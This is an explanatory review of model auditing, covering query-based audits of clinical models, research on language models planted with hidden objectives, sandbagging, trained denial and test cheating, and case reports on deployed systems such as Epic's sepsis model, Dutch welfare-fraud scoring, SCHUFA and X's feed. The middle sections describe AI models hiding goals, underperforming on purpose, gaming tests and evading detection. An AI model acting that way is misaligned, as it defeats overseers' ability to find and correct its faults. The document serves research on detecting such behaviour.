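Of the auditor's 1,089 checkable reports, 60 per cent failed a check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of these described something real but small, such as the steps that tree-based models always contain. Another 164, or 15 per cent of the checkable reports, described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model. The auditor listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 runs on clean models. A hospital that received such a list would have to check each item to tell whether its model had a serious fault, though a program can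 do this with further queries.

GPT-6 Astra was much less useful for discovering facts about strokes. It listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, but only 11 per cent held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent of random pairs of inputs. The auditor could describe a model accurately and still list relationships that did not hold, because some of what the model had learned was noise. An ordinary statistical scan produced a shorter list, of which 28 per cent held. When Liu and Yang first discarded candidates that failed a check on the training data, the two approaches did about equally well, at 33 and 30 per cent.

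These results contradict part of Casper and colleagues' case. Queries were enough to find nearly every flaw and to build a faithful description of each model. GPT-6 Astra's formulas reproduced on average 97.6 per cent of the variation in the models' outputs, although they typically had 128 terms, too many for a clinician to grasp quickly. For two neural networks, Liu and Yang also supplied the weights, which raised the share of variation reproduced only from 94.7 to 95.1 per cent. Neither network had a planted flaw, so the comparison does not show whether weights help an auditor find one.

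Small tabular models are also much easier to audit through queries than language models. Twenty-five inputs form only 300 pairs, so a program can test them all, and each input has a name and a medical meaning. Every query returns an exact number, so even a slight change is visible. The planted flaws were large and affected many patients. A language model accepts any text, and its answers to the same prompt may vary. It may misbehave only in conversations that an auditor would never think to start, and developers can train it to deny doing so.

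### A language model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. The auditors had to find the motive behind behavior that a user might notice, such as the odd recipes.

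Four teams worked blind with different levels of access, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the planted objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes on this task relied crucially on access to the training data. This fits how Marks and colleagues planted the objective, because anyone who searches the data for "reward model" can find the invented study. A flaw that arose by accident might leave no such document.

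Later teams replaced the human auditors with language-model agents, which can repeat the task many times. One of the tools they received was a sparse autoencoder. An activation is a list of numbers with no obvious meaning, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here h is the activation, each d is a fixed direction, and each a is the strength of that direction in this case. Training makes the sum close to h while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Researchers then look at the texts in which a direction is strongest and label it, for example as "chocolate in recipes". These labels are candidate concepts and may be wrong.

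Agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the planted documents, but failed with one whose data did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the tool may partly be an elaborate way to search for incriminating data. In their own audits, they trained the autoencoder on general text, and it did not help. It pointed to individual habits, such as one involving chocolate, but not to the idea of exploiting reward models.

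A natural language autoencoder uses two language models. One describes an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. Agents with this tool identified the hidden motive even when they could not see the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and descriptions of the model's activations mentioned known reward-model biases.

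More access did not always help. Agents that could search only the early training documents did better than agents that could also search the later training data. Agents tended to assume that the fault came from later training, so those with access to that data looked mainly there.

### False alarms in a contest between teams

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder contest, led by the UK AI Security Institute, on detecting sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team trained five models, making some deliberately underperform and giving the others harmless oddities such as frequent double negatives. The auditing team had to classify each one as sandbagging or not.

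In the first phase, the auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes like those that predicted R1's answers from its activations. A linear probe, the usual form, multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the activation if the total exceeds a threshold. The auditors classified only one model correctly. Their probes for deception detected one of the sandbagging models, but the harmless oddities also triggered them.

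In the second phase the auditors could also retrain the models, and they got two of the five right. Training on one correct example was enough to restore the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement was not proof of it. Taylor and colleagues still recommend such training before a test, because developers can use it to remove sandbagging without knowing which models are affected.

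Five models and one auditing team are too few to estimate success rates. The opposing team had also built the models to defeat the auditors, which probably made their faults harder to find than accidental ones.

### Tests over many models

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

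| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and many messages the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many replies whose opening words the agent dictates | 51.6% |
| Chat, and activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. A second language model wrote varied prompts for them, and without this help the same techniques did no better than chat. The auditor must still control the exact text the model receives, which a chat window doesn't allow. Two auditors with "query access" may therefore have quite different chances of success, depending on whether they have that control.

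Tools for reading or altering internals raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the same tools reduced success by about four percentage points. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which audits clinical language models with planted biases, auditors using queries also did better when a model tended to state its bias. A tool's success rate depends heavily on how researchers planted the flaw, so results from one set of models are weak evidence about another.

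Sheshadri and colleagues also found a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool finds relevant evidence but does not improve the agent's performance. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and never checked for cheating. Agents also wasted time on misleading evidence, such as false confessions from models altered to be more honest.

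Tools sometimes improved the agent's results. With ordinary chat, the agent identified one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder raised this to eight, but dictating the opening of the model's replies raised it to 15.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) examined how the value of internal access depends on whether a model explains itself truthfully. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to state their real rule, some learned to state a false one, and some received no training in explanation. An auditing program saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

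| What the auditor saw | No training in explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and gradient-based scores | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder readings | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Decisions and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

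Circuit tracing uses slopes to estimate how much each internal concept contributed to later concepts and to the answer, and draws the result as a graph. Neither circuit tracing nor the sparse autoencoder reliably helped, but the gradient-based method added about four to six points. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient-based method's scores largely reflected whether a fact belonged to the model's rule, while the output of several other tools mostly reflected which fact was present.

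Truthful explanations helped the auditor more than any internal tool did, but it did slightly worse with false ones than with none. An auditor who doesn't know whether a model's explanations are truthful would be safer using the gradients. The test probably understates what queries can achieve, because the auditor could not choose its own cases, whereas GPT-6 Astra did with the stroke models.

### Faults that nobody planted

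Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour that arose naturally in language models. In one case, Google's Gemma model said in 26 of 30 attempts that a short program returned random numbers from 2 to 9, when the range was actually 2 to 11. The names of the program's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled it. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

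The researchers then gave another language model the original conversation and asked whether an edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions did not improve with sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but their output almost never indicated that the feature caused the behaviour.

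Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted flaws are easier for these tools because they leave something out of place. If a model trained to hide a secret word has that word in its activations when nobody has mentioned it, an auditor can look for the odd concept. But the cause of a natural mistake is often an ordinary part of the prompt. The experiment also favours queries because the researchers established each cause by editing prompts and counting the results, for one or two dollars per investigation. The experiment is weaker evidence about questions that editing prompts can't settle, such as whether a model secretly believes it is being tested.

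### Use before release

Anthropic uses internal tools to audit its models before release. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that the model suspected a test without saying so. These signs appeared in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. Making the prompts more realistic tended to make the signs less common, as one would expect if they reflected real suspicion. However, nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so the percentages cannot show how often it occurred.

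The descriptions also contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for repeated themes and confirm them by other means. In one case, a rigged calculator returned 492, but Opus 4.6 ignored it and reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and circuit tracing supported this.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* says the tool "revealed" Claude Mythos Preview thinking about how to avoid detection after it cheated on a training task, while the technical paper says only that the descriptions suggest this. Karvonen and colleagues note that the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 also use internal tools in cases with no known answer, though the cards hedge most of these examples. The researchers examined four published cases in which natural language autoencoders had suggested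 a cause for a model's behaviour, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Three of the four researchers helped develop the tool, which makes their scepticism more credible.

In one of those cases, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. Researchers then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language. They could confirm the cause because they had access to the training data, which readers of the system card don't have.

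## Case reports: what happened when deployed systems were opened to inspection

Nobody knows in advance what an audit of a deployed system should find, unlike in an experiment where researchers have planted a fault in the model. The people who inspect a deployed system have to work out what it does to real patients, claimants or users, and then get somebody to change it.

### A health programme that ranked patients by cost

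Health systems in the United States buy software that identifies patients with complex needs so they can get extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product that affected millions of people. The researchers had the model's inputs, its risk scores and records of the patients' health. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, with more signs of uncontrolled illness.

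The developer had trained the model to predict health-care costs, treating a high predicted cost as a sign of poor health. But because access to care is unequal, the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Suppose two people have the same illnesses. One sees specialists easily and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the first person as needing more help.

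Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the bias had cut the number of Black patients selected for extra help by more than half. Removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving that help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Changing what the model predicted reduced the bias. The 46.5 per cent figure is calculated for a repaired system, so it does not show how many hospitals made the repair or whom they then helped.

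Someone with only query access would probably have missed the fault. Altering the inputs might have shown that larger past bills raised the score, which looks sensible. A faithful SHAP chart would not have revealed the fault either, because it explains a prediction of cost and cannot show that cost was the wrong thing to predict. The researchers needed private health records to find the fault, but not the model's weights.

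### Sepsis alerts that hospitals tested themselves

Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, built a proprietary model that warns staff which patients are at risk. Epic did not open the model to outsiders, so researchers compared its scores with what happened to patients in hospitals that used it. An outside validation in 2021 found that the model performed poorly.

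Other teams also validated the model externally, including Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), who tested it in two county emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the area under the ROC curve in outside validations of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

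Epic has since developed a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found areas under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92, a clear improvement on the earlier results. But staff received a great many alerts and only a low share were correct, which can happen even with a good model when the condition is rare. Results also varied widely between institutions.

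The outside studies came before the new version, but that does not prove they prompted it. Because results vary between hospitals, a good result in one is weak evidence about the next. The 2026 study therefore recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients and silence some alerts.

Hospitals could find all of this without seeing inside the model because they had both the scores and the diagnoses. An explanation attached to each alert, such as "rapid heart rate", might have helped a nurse decide what to check, but it could not have shown how often the alerts were wrong. Outcome data can also mislead if researchers misuse it. The model scores each patient repeatedly, and many validations use only the highest score. That score could count as a useful warning even if it came after the doctor had already started antibiotics.

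### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports (2023) spent two years trying to obtain the training data, model file and code of a government risk-scoring system, making more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries. Rotterdam handed over the model that the consultancy Accenture had built for it to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Feathers (2023) recounts in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that city officials sent the reporters key information by accident.

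The model scored roughly 30,000 people. Some people it flagged had to produce bank statements or proof of address. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports found that small errors had led to benefit cuts, large repayment demands and the complete loss of benefits.

The reporters worked with the magazine WIRED to rebuild the system and run invented people through it. A tester can change an invented recipient from "male" to "female" without changing anything else, which is rarely possible when comparing real case files. The reporters concluded, in an account carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, that the model was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender.

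Sources disagree about when and why the city stopped using the model. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city paused it in 2021, after government-backed auditors found that citizens could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data could bias the results. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, date its end to 2023 and credit the journalists. The city may have paused it first and abandoned it later. On either account, the auditors' findings came two years before the public saw the strongest evidence.

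Van Schie and colleagues also argue that anyone who had studied the model's categories alongside the history of Dutch welfare could have identified the bias before the city used it. The list of inputs would have justified suspicion, but measuring how much each characteristic raised a score required the model, or at least the ability to query it. Welfare recipients who did not know that the model had flagged them could neither examine the inputs nor measure their effects.

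### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Rotterdam told reporters that it had never run code designed to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam ran many such tests while developing its Smart Check model, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find problems in a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias.

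Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the same kind of glass-box model that Bin Tareaf and colleagues used to screen for heart attacks. It combined 15 facts about an applicant into a score, and anyone who scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. The facts did not include gender or ethnic background, but the designers knew that some of them could act as stand-ins. The city therefore had staff re-examine the applications that the first version flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table compares four ways of reading the results.

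| Measure of the first version | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Three of the measures show bias against people without Dutch nationality, and the last shows bias against Dutch people. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

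When groups really differ in the share of people who need investigating, a model cannot satisfy every measure. Suppose 40 in every 100 applicants in one group need investigating and 20 in every 100 in another. A model that catches half of them in each group and wrongly flags a tenth of everyone else looks fair by the third measure. But it flags 20 rightly and 6 wrongly in the first group, and 10 rightly and 8 wrongly in the second. A flag is therefore wrong 23 per cent of the time in the first group and 44 per cent in the second.

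Amsterdam tried to repair the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality whom staff had judged worth investigating, and more weight to those whom staff had not. On the test applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. Full-time parents fared worse than before, although the city had not meant to change anything for them.

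From June to August 2023 the city used the repaired model on all incoming applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. Investigations mostly increased, but the chance that one would find a real problem barely changed. The city shelved the project in November.

Part of the failure probably came from a threshold that was too low for real applicants. Staff had marked more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, whereas the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7 per cent of recipients. Raising the threshold could have fixed this part. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, even though anyone with the model could read its rule. An engineer can see from the curves how each fact affects a score, but needs the results of live cases to learn how many women the model wrongly flags.

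The city had the fullest access to these results and acted on them before journalists published anything. It also gave several versions of the model to Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. An outsider with only the public description would have learned much less. The pilot's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register lists equal treatment as an advantage, citing the city's own bias analysis.

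### A credit score that people can calculate

The German credit agency SCHUFA opened its system by redesigning it. In 2026 it introduced a score that runs from 100 to 999 points and uses twelve criteria, while the old one used about 250 pieces of data, according to PwC Legal. Consumers and companies now see the same score. SCHUFA says people can work out their own score without statistical expertise, using a free online account that also shows the data the agency holds on them. It calls the new score the world's first completely transparent credit score.

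*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses detailed complaints from March to May. Some people's ratings had dropped from "outstanding" to "acceptable" when the system changed, although their finances had not. One man with more than €300,000 readily available and no debts received 695 points. Others asked SCHUFA for reasons and got general remarks about the method, or no answer. When another consumer asked SCHUFA to correct the recorded age of an address, it offered to do so only if he paid for an official certificate.

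Some of these complaints would hardly have been possible under the old score. Because people could see the criteria, they could object to losing points for moving house, switching to a cheaper provider or never having owned a credit card. Customers can use the formula to check the arithmetic, but testing whether the criteria predict repayment requires records of who later paid their bills. vzbv presents no such test, so its complaints are stronger evidence of dissatisfaction and poor service than of a faulty score. It also selected striking cases, which cannot show how common the problems are.

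The federation reports no change to the formula in response, but SCHUFA said it was working on how the score treats people who switch contracts. New German rules on credit scoring took effect in November 2026, too recently to know whether they help.

### X's published recommendation code

The social network X has published code for its "For You" feed several times since 2023. The fullest outside inspection, *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), examined the September 2025 release, which is roughly 615,000 lines long. The audit started with the finished feed and traced each decision back to either its source in the code or something X had left out, which happened 13 times.

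One gap concerned the ranking formula. A model predicts how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it and so on, and the program adds up these probabilities after multiplying each by a weight:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here each p is a probability and each w is the importance that X gives to that kind of response. X had published 30 weights, but all were set to 0.0 because its servers load the real values from elsewhere. With the published values, every post would score zero. The release also lacked the prediction model and the instructions for Grok, the language model that labels posts as spam or low quality.

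Even so, the code contained some evidence about X's choices. In 2023 it boosted the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which people can buy, multiplying them by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025 those boosts no longer ran, but the program still passed an author's checkmark to the prediction model, and outsiders cannot see whether or how the model used it. Bekavac and Mayer also found that Grok could label posts as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code states that the label does not affect recommendations, and nothing in the release contradicts this. The program can also record how many posts of each kind a user saw, though this is off by default.

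A careless reading of the code would have produced false findings, because X had left old components in place, including 36 references to settings that no longer existed. These looked like further gaps until Bekavac and Mayer checked whether the current feed used them.

X published a rewritten version of its algorithm's code in January 2026. Wiedemann, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, judged it less transparent than earlier versions, which had contained separate measurements for Elon Musk's posts and for the two main American parties. Researchers told Engadget that they could not reproduce the feed, because X had withheld the trained model, its training data and the weights (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

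In August X went much further. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the new release included working weights, under which copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that X also published its filters and that outsiders can run the ranking and scoring parts. Users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file on how the system treated them. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) found that the file contains mostly aggregate statistics in a raw format that few people would want to read.

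The audit did not cover the August release, which probably closes some of the 13 gaps. It is harder to prove that X's servers run the published code. In July, *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (The News International, 2026) reported a promise to let third parties check this. Tang (2026), who helped with the August release, explains in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that publishing the weights would not by itself show which system they belonged to.

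Outsiders can detect some effects of the feed without seeing its code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a study that used newly created accounts and found a right-leaning bias during the 2024 US election, and a randomised experiment in which ranking by engagement amplified hostile posts about political opponents. Such studies can establish that a skew exists, and the code can help locate its cause, such as a boost for paying users, but nobody has yet combined the two kinds of evidence to trace a particular harm on X to a particular line of code. The boosts for paying users disappeared from the running code between 2023 and 2025, but no evidence connects that change to people who had read the code.

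### Why some inspections led to repair

| System | What revealed the problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Health-risk software | Comparing patients' illness at equal scores | A new target reduced the bias |
| Epic sepsis model | Comparing alerts with diagnoses | A better version, still with many false alarms |
| Rotterdam | An audit, then tests on invented people | The city stopped using it |
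| Smart Check | Results from live applications | A repair that failed, then cancellation |
| SCHUFA's score | Complaints, without repayment data | No reported change to the formula |
| X's feed | Tracing the published code | More code, but no repair known to result |

In the first two cases the systems improved, and in the two Dutch cities officials withdrew them. Withdrawing a model ends the harm it causes, but its replacement may also have faults. Amsterdam's human screening was also biased against women, who were more likely than men to face a needless investigation.

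Outcome data made the largest difference, because it showed whether a model that looked reasonable was choosing the wrong people. In the two hospital cases, researchers checked this without seeing inside the model. Rotterdam is a partial exception, because tests on invented people can expose discrimination without outcome data, though they can't show whether the model finds fraud.

Someone also needed the power to act on the findings. A developer can retrain its model and a city can switch one off, but journalists and X's readers can only publish what they find. Even official action may not end every use of a system's method. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a Dutch scorecard for welfare fraud that went out of national use in 2020. Reporters found through information requests that several municipalities had kept using other software with exactly the same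 scoring method.

Regulators can sometimes supply this power. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* announced that TikTok had probably broken the Digital Services Act through the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommendations. According to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026), the Commission thinks TikTok did not properly assess how its feed could repeatedly show people the same kind of harmful material. The proposed fixes would change how the algorithm sets its priorities. The finding is preliminary, so it does not yet count as a repair.

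Repairs also need testing, as Amsterdam's experience shows. If the city had stopped after its second round of tests, it would have had good results for a model that later failed. The four-system study of Epic's second version confirmed an improvement but also found that the false alarms remained. X's users have no comparable way to check a change because they cannot see which version ranked their feed last month.

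### What disclosure costs

Critics of disclosure worry first that people will game the system. After X's January release, users posted long threads of advice on how to go viral, one of which had more than 350,000 views. John Thickstun, a Cornell University computer scientist, told Engadget that nobody could draw those conclusions from what X had published. The August weights are more useful to cheats, who could pay people to copy links. Tang also warns of fraud if a company simply releases the weights a system runs on. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms change such weights often, so old ones soon stop being useful to both cheats and auditors.

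Honest people may change their behaviour too. Some people who complained about SCHUFA's score felt they had to avoid switching providers in case they lost points. If the criterion is a poor guide to whether someone pays their bills, publishing it has given people a reason to pay more for electricity or banking without making lending safer.

Privacy limits what an agency can hand over. In Rotterdam, journalists had access that let them prove discrimination but also examine welfare recipients' personal data. Amsterdam could not legally share individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals. Lighthouse Reports thinks this could become a model for other audits, but the process was slow, and the journalists had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign that the city had invented numbers, but it failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results.

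Companies also cite trade secrets. Bekavac and Mayer accept that no large platform will reveal everything, and that full details of its moderation rules would help organised groups evade them. Outsiders cannot tell from the release whether something was left out for such a reason. Bekavac and Mayer suggest using their list of gaps to make precise requests under the Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers seek data that platforms do not publish. A company that is open in one respect may not be open in others. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

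Published material may also be of little use or reassure people without good reason. Thickstun objected that X's partial releases create a "pretense" of transparency by suggesting that outsiders can audit the feed. Even simple figures can be misreported. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, took a 2023 file to mean that a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like half a retweet, which would make a reply worth 54 likes. Bekavac and Mayer put it at 27 likes.

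These cases are a selected sample, so nobody can calculate from them how often inspection works. Lighthouse Reports contacted dozens of cities before it chose Rotterdam, and Feathers observes that most are less forthcoming. Agencies that refuse every request leave no case to study, and audits that find nothing wrong seldom make the news. France's social security agency confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its risk-scoring model for bias.
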